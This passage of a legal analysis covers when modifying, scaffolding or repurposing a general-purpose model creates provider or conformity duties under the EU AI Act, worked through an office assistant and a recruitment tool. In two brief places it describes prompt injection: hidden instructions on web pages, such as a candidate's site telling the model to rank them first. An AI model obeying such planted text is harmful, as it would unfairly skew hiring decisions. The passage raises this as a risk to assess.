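The revision dropped the rule for modifications that push an ordinary model past 10^25 FLOP. If a modifier adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would normally create a presumption of systemic risk. But the modifier has used only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, and the original provider didn't train the modified version. Under the compute thresholds alone, nobody would be responsible for assessing it. The same gap exists for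 any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. In the draft, the Commission explained that it wanted to cover such cases because the original model would never have had a systemic-risk assessment, and that reason still holds.

The July 2025 text appears to be the current one. On 1 May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) was still dated 18 July 2025 and listed no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these are more likely to be errors than signs of a new version, because the contents it describes match the 2025 text. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines when experience, court rulings or changes in technology require it. It has described the one-third criterion as mainly forward-looking,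 since few modifications reach it now.

### Could a scaffold meet the test?

In section 3.2 of the guidelines, the Commission doesn't discuss scaffolds, so any answer is an inference from its wording and reasons. For a scaffold to make the company that built it a model provider, each of these statements would have to be true:

1. The company is separate from the original provider and doesn't act on its behalf.
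2. Adding the scaffold modifies the model.
3. The modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
4. A significant change is enough even if it used no training compute.
5. The company places the modified model on the EU market under its own name.

The company with the office assistant easily meets the conditions about independence and the market, because it acts for itself and offering a model inside an application counts as placing it on the market.

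The hardest part of the argument is showing that the company has modified the model. In its favour, the Commission doesn't limit modification to fine-tuning, and the Blue Guide's test is based on how a product's performance or purpose has changed, whatever caused the change. Sun and colleagues also conclude that modification and provider status remain uncertain because the Act doesn't define a model.

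But the Commission seems to have meant training, or at least some change to the weights, when it wrote about modification. In the guidelines, it writes that downstream companies may modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which makes sense only if modifying and integrating are different acts. It also describes a company that integrates someone else's model into a product as the possible provider of the system, without suggesting that the company has modified the model. If integration counted as modification, almost every product built on a model would contain a modified model, because under Recital 97 a model needs extra components to become a system. A modifier must also have a copyright policy for its training data and publish a summary of that data, and these duties fit scaffolds badly because adding a browser or a memory involves no training data.

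Even if adding a scaffold counted as a modification, the company would become the model's provider only if it had changed the *model's* capabilities, not just the product's. If OpenAI is right that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness suppressed an existing ability, a better harness reveals that ability without changing the model. When a capability exists only in the combination of models and scaffold, as with Land's panel of models and judges, it's more natural to attribute it to the system.

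Systemic risk is a better candidate, because it depends partly on a model's reach and how people use it. A scaffold that lets many unskilled people use a model's most dangerous capabilities might raise that risk even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

A regulator could avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring behaviour directly. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), sets out two ways to decide whether a modified model is a new one. An assessor can compare capability profiles or individual answers before and after the change, or use proxies such as the compute and data that went into it. The direct comparison could detect the effect of a scaffold if the assessor ran the model inside it, but a training-compute proxy can't. The European Commission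 (2025) reports that this study and five others informed its guidelines, but it chose the training-compute proxy, and the study doesn't represent its official position.

A company may become a model's provider even if its modification falls below the one-third compute threshold. This threshold is an indicative criterion, which means that it is evidence of whether a change is significant. The Commission states that it will always need to assess individual cases. It uses the same term for the 10^23 FLOP criterion that identifies general-purpose models, where it expressly allows exceptions in both directions, so it would be odd if the one-third figure were rigid. A strict reading would excuse a modifier that removed a model's safeguards with little training, as well as the modifier in the earlier example that pushed a model past 10^25 FLOP.

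The European Commission's less formal explanations differ on when a modifier becomes a provider. In its published answers, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, which sounds like a fixed rule. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission policy page that summarises the guidelines, mentions only "significant modifications" and gives no figure. The guidelines carry more weight than either explanation, but a company that had relied on the published answers would have a fair complaint if the Commission later treated it as a provider for a change that used no training compute.

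The Commission also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change systemic risk. This argument gives little support for treating ordinary scaffolds the same way, because browsers, code interpreters and memories are common, and a developer can test its model with them before release. If the original provider can foresee the change, there is less reason to make the customer a second provider.

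An unusual scaffold, such as Land's combination of two companies' models, is harder for either developer to foresee. In that respect, someone who builds one is rather like a large-scale modifier. That doesn't necessarily make the scaffold a modification, because the Commission gives foresight only as a reason for setting the threshold where it did.

The company in the opening example is therefore very unlikely to become a model provider by building its scaffold, mainly because it hasn't modified the model in the sense the guidelines seem to intend. The zero in the compute column supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

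### Becoming a provider without modifying the model

A company can become a model's provider for reasons unrelated to compute. Some developers may keep their models out of the EU to avoid complying with the AI Act. Section 3.1.3 of the European Commission's guidelines covers this situation.

If a developer first supplies its model to a software company outside the EU market, and that company then sells a product containing the model in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market. The developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including use inside products meant for the EU, the software company becomes the provider.

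A company can become a model's provider without changing its weights. If a developer has said it doesn't want its model in the EU, a company that adds only a browser and a memory to the model and sells the result in Germany would have a model provider's duties, because it brought the model into the EU against the developer's stated wishes. The scaffold is irrelevant, since the company would have the same duties if it had added only a chat window.

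The Commission doesn't say what form the exclusion must take. A licence that forbids EU use and mentions integration into products would presumably be enough, but a vague statement that the developer doesn't target Europe probably wouldn't. The outcome is less clear if a company inside the EU downloads the weights from a public website despite such a licence, because the Commission describes a developer handing over the model outside the EU market.

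These duties could be heavier than those of a company that retrained the model on an enormous scale. As explained below, a modifier has to document only its modification. A company that has modified nothing can't rely on that limit, so it would seem to have to document the whole model, although the Commission doesn't spell this out. It would have to describe training it didn't carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. If the model also carries systemic risk, the company would have to assess and mitigate that risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, notes that obligations may apply at both model and system level, and here one company would be the provider of both. Before building on a model from outside the EU, a company should therefore check the licence for a territorial exclusion, even if it plans no fine-tuning.

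### What the new provider must do

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has the usual documentation and copyright duties, but Recital 109 limits them to the modification. According to the European Commission, the technical file for authorities and the information for companies that build on the model need to cover only what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data used for the modification. Someone who retrained the 70-billion-parameter model on six trillion new tokens, for example, would have to account for those six trillion but not the original 15 trillion.

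A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. The open-source exemption covers this duty and the two documentation files, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

The technical file must record how the provider tested the model and what the results were, but none of this amounts to a systemic-risk assessment.

If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier becomes a provider, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The modifier may argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk, but it can't base the argument on safeguards it has added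 or plans to add. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing.

The modifier must also carry out the systemic-risk assessment and protect the model against theft and attack. The final guidelines don't state whether this assessment may be limited to the modification. The European Commission's April draft clearly ruled that out and would have required the modifier to assess the modified model anew, using whatever information it could get about the original. Orrick summarises the final text as limiting a modifier's duties to the modification, without distinguishing between models with and without systemic risk.

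The draft's approach is still more convincing. In the final guidelines, the Commission explains the limit in the part on ordinary duties and doesn't repeat it for systemic risk. It also justifies the heavier duties on the ground that the original provider couldn't foresee the change. An assessor can't measure such a change by looking at the added training alone, because new training may interact with the model's existing abilities, so the assessor has to test the finished model. The original provider remains responsible for its own version.

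The Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A modifier that unknowingly crossed the one-third threshold, and so published no summary, could expect a similar request.

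## When a change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment

A company that isn't a model provider may still have to reassess its product if it sells a high-risk system. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies such a system, and the one-third compute threshold doesn't apply. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) therefore determines which updates a provider must assess before release.

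### The definition in Article 3(23)

As Schnurr sets it out, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a change to an AI system that has already reached the market or entered service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

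A change meets the third condition if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, a recruitment tool that starts grading school exams meets the condition because its purpose has changed, even if its compliance is unaffected.

The definition refers to the system and does not mention weights, training or compute. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples, and neither involves training. A new tool or a revised system prompt can therefore qualify if it meets the other conditions.

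Companies used to the model rules can easily miss that a high-risk system can be substantially modified even when its underlying model is unchanged. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric et al., 2025) describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build AI agents. Unique AI regards itself as a distributor rather than a provider, partly because it adds prompts, retrieval and database queries without altering the language model, and partly because it excludes high-risk uses. The second reason matters much more under the system rules, because if a customer ran a high-risk system on the platform, a change to that system could still be a substantial modification.

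The first condition also requires the change to come after release, but it can be unclear whether it does. Suppose a vendor sends a tenth of its customers to a version with a new browser tool, to compare it with the current version. Schnurr notes that this could count either as research on a future version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world testing under rules that require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that tests the browser tool on real job applicants without following these rules may already have modified its system.

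It can also be hard to say which system has changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates the risk of an operation, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients. This makes it more accurate for elderly patients, but the second system now receives scores unlike those its provider validated it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. The risk to patients has changed, but on a literal reading neither system has undergone a substantial modification, because the recalibration was planned and nobody has altered the second system.

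### Where changes occur

Schnurr proposes that the Commission's guidelines sort changes by where they occur. The table's last column adds whether each type of change alters the weights of the system's main model.

| Layer | Schnurr's examples | Change to the main model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, distillation, a new architecture, removing learned information | Usually |
| System | External tools, more data sources, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts that unlock capabilities | None |
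| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails, different safety thresholds | Usually none |
| Organisation | Different human oversight, new responsibility for monitoring, transfer of control between provider and deployer | None |

The organisational changes fit the definition least well. If a retailer cuts the number of recruiters checking the system's rankings from two to one, it may weaken human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements. But the Act defines an AI system as machine-based, so a staffing change is arguably not a change to the system. It would fit the definition more easily if the software also changed, for example if the vendor removed the screen on which the second recruiter approved each rejection.

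### When a change affects compliance

The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A change can affect one of these while leaving most of the others unchanged. If a vendor rewrites a system prompt so that a recruitment tool stops giving reasons for its rankings, the tool's accuracy may stay the same, but recruiters will find it harder to spot and overrule its mistakes.

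The Act doesn't explain what it means to "affect" compliance. A workable middle reading is that a change affects compliance if the provider can no longer rely on its earlier assessment to show that the system meets a requirement. The narrowest reading would count a change only if the system no longer meets a requirement, which would defeat the purpose of a new conformity assessment, since the assessment is meant to find out whether the changed system complies. The broadest reading would count any measurable difference in behaviour, so almost every software update would need an assessment.

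Recital 128 suggests a fairly low threshold because it covers a change that "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires compliance to be affected. A recital can't widen an article, so a possible effect is probably not enough. The difference is smaller in practice because a vendor often can't tell whether a new tool has affected accuracy or bias without testing it, so it has to examine the change before deciding that no formal assessment is necessary.

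Schnurr suggests three signs that a change affects compliance: new functions that create new or greater risks, a significant effect on how well the system does its job, and a significant effect on qualities such as bias, robustness or interpretability. The word "significant" doesn't appear in Article 3(23). This threshold would exclude trivial updates, but it would also let providers dismiss effects that are small on average. For example, a model update might raise a recruitment tool's overall accuracy by two points while making it worse for applicants over 55.

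### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation (as reproduced in myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them at that time.

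Like the rule, this exception is not limited to changes in a model's weights. The European Commission's text of the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A recruitment tool that stores recruiters' past decisions and adjusts later rankings to match seems to fit that description, even though its weights never change. The vendor could therefore plan for this adaptation in its first assessment. But as Schnurr notes, changes must stay within the limits that the provider set in its risk assessment. If the tool began ranking older applicants lower because recruiters had habitually passed over them, the vendor could hardly claim to have assessed that result and found it acceptable.

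Planned changes to systems that don't learn also require no new assessment, because Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment from its definition of "substantial modification". For example, a vendor might plan to let its tool consult public registers of professional qualifications. If the vendor tests the tool with and without this feature in the first assessment and documents the results, it can switch the feature on a year later without a new assessment.

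The more a provider covers in its initial conformity assessment, the fewer later changes will require a new one. Schnurr calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice, and it also affects customers. A provider that assesses its tool for a single narrow configuration saves money before launch, but a customer that departs from that configuration is then more likely to have substantially modified the system.

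A provider must plan a change specifically enough to assess its consequences, so it doesn't gain the same freedom by writing in its documentation that it "may connect additional tools". Under Article 3(23), a change need only be "foreseen or planned", and the explicit requirement for a prior assessment applies only to learning systems, but the provider must have foreseen or planned the change *in the conformity assessment*. A provider can't show that a system complies when connected to tools it hasn't specified, and if such a general sentence were enough, a provider could exempt every future change.

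### When a customer or reseller makes the change

A provider that modifies its own system remains the provider and carries out the new assessment. If anyone else modifies the system and it is still high-risk, Article 25(1)(b) makes that party the provider. This applies to distributors, importers and deployers, so a company that bought a finished product can become responsible for showing that the product complies.

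Article 43(4) requires a new assessment whether the modified system will be distributed further or will only continue to be used by its current deployer. A retailer that adds a browser to its own copy of a recruitment tool is therefore in the same position as a software company that sells the altered version to others.

Under Article 25(1)(a), a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, although the parties may allocate the obligations differently by contract. For example, a staffing agency that licenses a recruitment tool and offers it under its own brand becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the system. Rebranding alone shouldn't count as a substantial modification under Article 43(4), but the agency still needs access to the existing assessment and documentation because it is now responsible for the system's compliance.

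Endal and colleagues say the definition of substantial modification is vague and creates uncertainty for businesses. They put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue.

### Guidance from other product rules

The Commission doesn't appear to have issued its promised guidelines on substantial modification yet. Mayer Brown's 2026 survey of new guidance lists draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published in May, and final guidelines on transparency, adopted in July, but none on substantial modification. The text of Article 96 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk sets no deadline for these guidelines, although it requires guidelines on the overlap with product legislation by 1 August 2027. Providers may therefore have to make their first decisions without official guidance.

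EU product law is the best substitute, because Recital 128 expressly follows the notion of substantial modification already established there. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria:

- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It now poses a different kind of hazard, or a greater risk, of the sort that the applicable EU product rules address.
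- Someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

The second criterion helps explain when a change "affects" compliance. It supports the view that a change does so only if it creates a new hazard or raises a risk, so an update that only fixes a fault normally wouldn't. The Blue Guide likewise allows software updates and repairs to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. However, the Blue Guide's criteria must all be met, whereas under the AI Act either an effect on compliance or a change of purpose is enough. The guide also isn't legally binding, though the EU's new Machinery Regulation makes a similar definition binding from January 2027.

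Even when a modification requires a new conformity assessment, the Blue Guide doesn't require the manufacturer to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. If the same approach applies to AI, a vendor that adds a browser to its system would have to retest properties such as accuracy, bias and cybersecurity, but it could reuse its records of how it trained the model.

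The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, is a closer parallel. It also defines a substantial modification as a change after release that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. The Commission's draft guidance, which was not final when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, distinguishes substantial software updates from routine ones by whether they introduce new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk.

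Under that approach, connecting a language model to the open web is a serious change. Anyone who can edit a page the model reads can hide instructions in it, and the model may follow them. A version without a browser didn't have that weakness. Schnurr cautions that the guidance covers only cybersecurity, so the AI Act should adopt its method more than its thresholds.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a provision to the AI Act under which a high-risk system is deemed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. A vendor that relies on this provision and adds a new tool would have to check whether the system still meets those conditions. Even if it does, the tool could affect accuracy or human oversight, which the provision doesn't cover.

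An EU coordination group has published a decision flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes for medical devices. Schnurr recommends similar lists for AI. The medical guidance was written to help decide whether a device approved under the old rules has changed so much that it loses its transitional treatment under the new ones. It is therefore a better guide to the AI Act's transitional rule in Article 111(2) than to new assessments in general.

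All of these sources support keeping ordinary maintenance possible. Schnurr wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime, so that companies don't delay improvements for fear of triggering an assessment. Schnurr also suggests periodic review as a possible way to catch small updates that add up.

### Five changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined skills profile. The table takes four changes from Schnurr's example and adds a fifth, in which the vendor only connects a browser. The assumption throughout is that the high-risk rules already apply and the purpose stays the same.

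| Change | Who makes it | Main model's weights | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of video recordings | Retailer | May stay the same | Substantial |
| Different scoring weights and cut-off | Retailer | Same | Not substantial within the assessed range |
| Routine retraining | Retailer | Changed | Not substantial if it follows an assessed plan |
| New underlying model | Vendor | Replaced | Substantial unless an assessed plan covers it |
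| Browser | Vendor | Same | Substantial if it can influence rankings |

**Video analysis.** The retailer adds a feature that examines candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they suit the job. In Schnurr's original case, the retailer also starts using the system to judge existing employees for promotion, which changes the system's purpose, but the video feature alone would probably require a new conformity assessment. It introduces a type of data that the vendor never assessed, and the risk that candidates lose out because of an accent, a disability or a poor camera. The retailer would become the provider of the modified system.

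A new assessment wouldn't make every such feature lawful. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, so a feature that claimed to detect whether a candidate was nervous or enthusiastic could be prohibited. If the feature sorted people by biometric characteristics, the system might also fall under the rules for biometric systems, which may require an outside body to take part in the assessment.

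**Scoring weights.** The retailer uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. These "scoring weights" are settings, unrelated to the weights inside the model. Schnurr observes that changing them can shift the system's risk profile even if the code and training data stay the same. For instance, if the retailer gives more credit for uninterrupted employment, the tool may lower the ranking of parents who took time off to raise children.

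The vendor plainly foresaw that customers would use the settings page it built, but it may not have assessed every setting they can choose. A retailer that stays within a range the vendor tested and stated in its instructions has not made an unplanned change. The retailer has a much weaker defence if the vendor tested only the default settings, even if it chose only settings that the page offered. A sensible vendor would limit the controls to values it has tested.

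**Routine retraining.** The retailer's HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The weights change every time, but this is one of the easiest changes to plan for because the vendor can specify the kind of data, the training method and the results that a new version must achieve. The special exception for learning systems may not apply, since staff start the retraining and the system doesn't adapt automatically, but the general exclusion for planned changes has the same effect.

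A plan that describes only the method would be incomplete, because the same method can produce very different models. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained language models to recognise false answers in 36 setups, each combining a model with an amount of training data. They ran each setup 59 times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. In one setup, most models reached an accuracy of about 97%, but 12 of the 59 fell below the required 70%, and several did little better than guessing. Another method never failed in 59 training runs on its original task but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data from a related task.

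These failure rates come from a detector of false answers, so they don't apply to a recruitment tool. But they do show that one successful training run at the time of the first assessment is weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Even a setup that fails in one run out of ten has about a 10% chance (0.9^22) of showing no failures in 22 runs. The vendor's plan should therefore include a test that every retrained version has to pass before anyone uses it, with separate results for different groups of applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Choi and colleagues argue that for a system its owner regularly retrains, the declared accuracy should describe the whole training setup, because one version's accuracy doesn't predict the next version's.

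**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes how accurately the system predicts a candidate's suitability. Schnurr leaves open whether this requires a new assessment, since that depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update. A general promise to update the model shouldn't count as anticipating it, because the vendor can't have assessed a model that didn't exist yet. But the vendor could have set out in advance the tests to run on a replacement and the scores it must reach, and there would be a good case for treating a replacement that meets them as a planned change.

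The new model's better scores on public benchmarks wouldn't be enough to decide whether the system needs a new conformity assessment, because those benchmarks test other tasks in other scaffolds. A model that reasons better in general may still respond differently to the vendor's old prompts or treat some groups of applicants worse.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the model's developer updates the model behind the same connection without telling anyone, because the recruitment system then changes without any action by the vendor. Article 3(23) covers a change to the system whoever makes it, so the vendor would still seem to need a new assessment if the update affects compliance. Treating the developer as the new provider of every recruitment tool built on its model would be strange, since it changed one component for all its customers and may not know that this product exists. A vendor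 can reduce the problem by contracting for a fixed version of the model.

**A browser.** The vendor gives the system a browser so that it can look up previous employers and check qualifications. It trains nothing, keeps the same scoring criteria and still ranks candidates for the same jobs. This change nevertheless has a strong claim to be substantial if the first assessment didn't cover it, because it affects several requirements at once:

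- The system now draws on information of uneven quality. It may find more about a candidate from a large city than about one from a village, or confuse two people with the same name.
- The earlier accuracy tests no longer describe the product, because a ranking can depend on pages that change from day to day.
- The old logs may not show which page influenced a decision, which makes it harder for a recruiter to check or overrule it.
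- A candidate could hide an instruction on a personal website telling the model to place them first.

A different tool might not require a new assessment. Suppose the vendor connects a calendar that suggests interview times after a recruiter has approved the shortlist. The calendar can't influence who gets an interview, so the earlier assessment still supports the conclusion that the system complies, as long as the calendar introduces no serious security weakness. The company might describe both changes as "added one external tool", so a rule based on the number of tools would not distinguish them.

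If the retailer, rather than the vendor, connected the browser, the technical analysis would be the same but the retailer would become the provider. If the vendor had tested browsing in its first assessment and restricted it to a list of professional registers, either company could switch it on within those limits without a new assessment.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the new rules apply to high-risk systems released before the rules take effect only if their designs later change significantly. The original version set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and activeMind.legal's *Article 111* still shows that version. The amended version instead uses the date on which Chapter III applies. Parts of that chapter apply on different dates, but the natural reading is that the cut-off depends on the type of system, so for recruitment tools it is 2 December 2027.

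The article mentions only changes in design, whereas the original recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to changes in "design or intended purpose". The recital equates such a change with a substantial modification. This is awkward to apply to older systems, because they have usually never had an initial conformity assessment in which the vendor could have planned the change. The remaining test is whether the change would affect compliance with the requirements if they applied.

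Under that test, adding a browser that influences rankings would probably end the exemption, because it changes both the system's architecture and its risks. It is less clear whether routine retraining would, since it can make a tool less fair without changing its design in any ordinary sense. A vendor could argue that the training procedure is part of the design and has stayed the same, while a regulator could reply that this distinction doesn't help an applicant harmed by the new version.

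The exemption gives vendors a reason to release products early and then leave them alone. A vendor that wants to rely on Article 111(2) would benefit from keeping a dated copy of its prompts, tool list, settings and model version as they stood on the cut-off date. Without one, it would struggle to show later that the design hasn't significantly changed.

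## When a new purpose turns a general assistant into a high-risk system

The office assistant from the opening example can become a high-risk system if someone gives it a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever makes that change becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must complete a full conformity assessment, even if the software stays the same. Adding tools to the assistant, however many, does not count as a substantial modification, because that concept applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

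### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. A list of everything the software could do doesn't establish its purpose.

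The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines separately, from a system's intended purpose. For example, the maker of a spelling checker can foresee that some employer will use it to reject applicants who make mistakes, but that doesn't make recruitment the checker's intended purpose.

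For a system that is already high-risk, an unplanned change to the assessed purpose is itself a substantial modification under Article 3(23). Schnurr suggests that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial, but finds it harder to judge a wider use within the same category. The retailer in the earlier example would present this harder case if it used the tool for every job it advertises, with no new data or features, when the vendor had assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs.

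A system's intended purpose includes the specific context of use, so two recruitment uses can have different purposes. If a system was intended for ranking candidates for shop assistant jobs, using it to rank candidates for finance director looks like a new purpose. Using it for warehouse staff, who need much the same skills, may not be. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify the threshold, and notes that a modification can also take a system out of the high-risk class.

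### A new purpose without new software

Article 25(1)(c) covers AI systems, expressly including general-purpose ones, that are on the market or in service and have not been classified as high-risk. It applies to distributors, deployers and other third parties. An original provider that gives its own system a high-risk purpose remains the provider and must carry out the assessment itself.

The rule doesn't mention technical changes. The table applies it to an office assistant whose maker has consistently excluded high-risk uses.

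| Change | Effect on the software | Purpose afterwards | New provider under Article 25(1)(c)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker adds a browser, a code interpreter and a memory | Large | Office work | No |
| A customer fine-tunes the model to match its house style | New weights | Office work | No |
| A customer writes a prompt that ranks job applicants | A few lines of text | Recruitment | Yes, the customer |
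| A school uses the assistant to grade exams | None | Education | Yes, the school |

A new scaffold could double the assistant's success rate on long tasks without changing the answer in the last column. Annex III lists uses, mostly ones in which a system affects decisions about people, and even a weak system can make those decisions badly. A company that watches only for technical changes can therefore fail to notice that it has become a provider, which may happen when it emails staff to say they can now use the assistant for shortlisting.

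### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 3(12) is hard to apply to a product that its maker sells for almost any use. The Commission addressed this problem in draft classification guidelines published on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. Consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

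Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as useful across many contexts and functions and doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start. The Commission would apply this presumption particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

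A disclaimer doesn't defeat the presumption if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use it disclaims. For example, a provider can't rely on terms of service that forbid use in recruitment if its home page shows a recruiter reading an AI-generated shortlist. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out that this may be a high bar, because many providers of general-purpose tools advertise them for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions.

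The presumption also makes capability relevant to a test where it otherwise wouldn't matter. Suppose the office assistant's maker has always advertised it "for every department". When the assistant could only draft text, it was barely practical for sorting 500 job applications. With access to files, a code interpreter and a memory, it can sort them in an afternoon. The sales page hasn't changed, but the Commission would now have more reason to read it as covering recruitment. A scaffold can therefore widen what a vague description covers, though it doesn't change the purpose of a system with clear limits.

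Article 25(1)(c) gives a good reason not to push the presumption too far. It refers to general-purpose AI systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. That reference would have little purpose if nearly every general assistant were high-risk from its release. The presumption is therefore consistent with the provision only if a vendor can realistically exclude high-risk uses.

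DLA Piper also argues that the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool, because the user decides what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. More accurately, a user who departs from the provider's purpose can become a provider under Article 25, and the user's own purpose is then the intended purpose.

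The vendor's marketing can therefore determine the customer's role. If the vendor advertised the assistant for recruitment, a customer that ranks applicants with it is using it as intended and remains a deployer. The vendor should then have carried out the conformity assessment. If the vendor effectively excluded recruitment, a customer that uses the assistant this way becomes the provider. The customer's role is less certain if the vendor should have classified the assistant as high-risk but didn't. Article 25(1)(c), read literally, might still apply to the customer, because the system "has not been classified as high-risk". The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could settle this.

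Under the draft, the European Commission also treats linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Suppose one agent extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with a job advertisement and a third sends invitations to the best matches. They would count as one system because together they select candidates, even if the extraction agent would be harmless alone. The rule covers agents that coordinate linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

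Procedural functions that are separable and don't influence the decision can still be exempt. Another passage in the draft seems to deny that exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever it contributes. Taken literally, the passage would make a program that only detects duplicate CVs high-risk because an agent calls it. But it refers back to a paragraph on a different subject, so it is more likely a drafting error than a deliberate second rule.

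### The missing baseline

The rules on substantial modification use a system's initial conformity assessment as the baseline. Only high-risk systems need this assessment, so a general assistant usually has no baseline, and Schnurr concludes that the rules don't apply to general-purpose systems in the same way. The developer of the underlying model keeps technical documentation, but it describes the model, not how well the finished assistant does a particular job.

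Article 25(1)(c) avoids part of this problem because it compares purposes, which requires an earlier purpose but no earlier test results. If the maker of a transcription tool says that it turns meetings into text, using it to score job interviews is clearly a new purpose. But when an assistant is described only as something that "helps with everyday work", a customer could argue that ranking applicants is everyday work for a recruiter.

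A company that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool has no earlier high-risk tests to reuse. As the new provider, it must show that software written by someone else meets every requirement, although the original provider may have to help.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts certain systems with an Annex III purpose if they do only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons before release and register the system. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt, but a similar system that also evaluates CVs against the description is high-risk. A vendor that adds CV evaluation to an exempt system can check the change against its written reasons and see that they no longer hold,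 because the system now has a different role in recruitment.

### A CV-ranking tool made by prompting alone

In an example from Schnurr, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt template and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company does no training and leaves the chat system unchanged, but Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the system's purpose.

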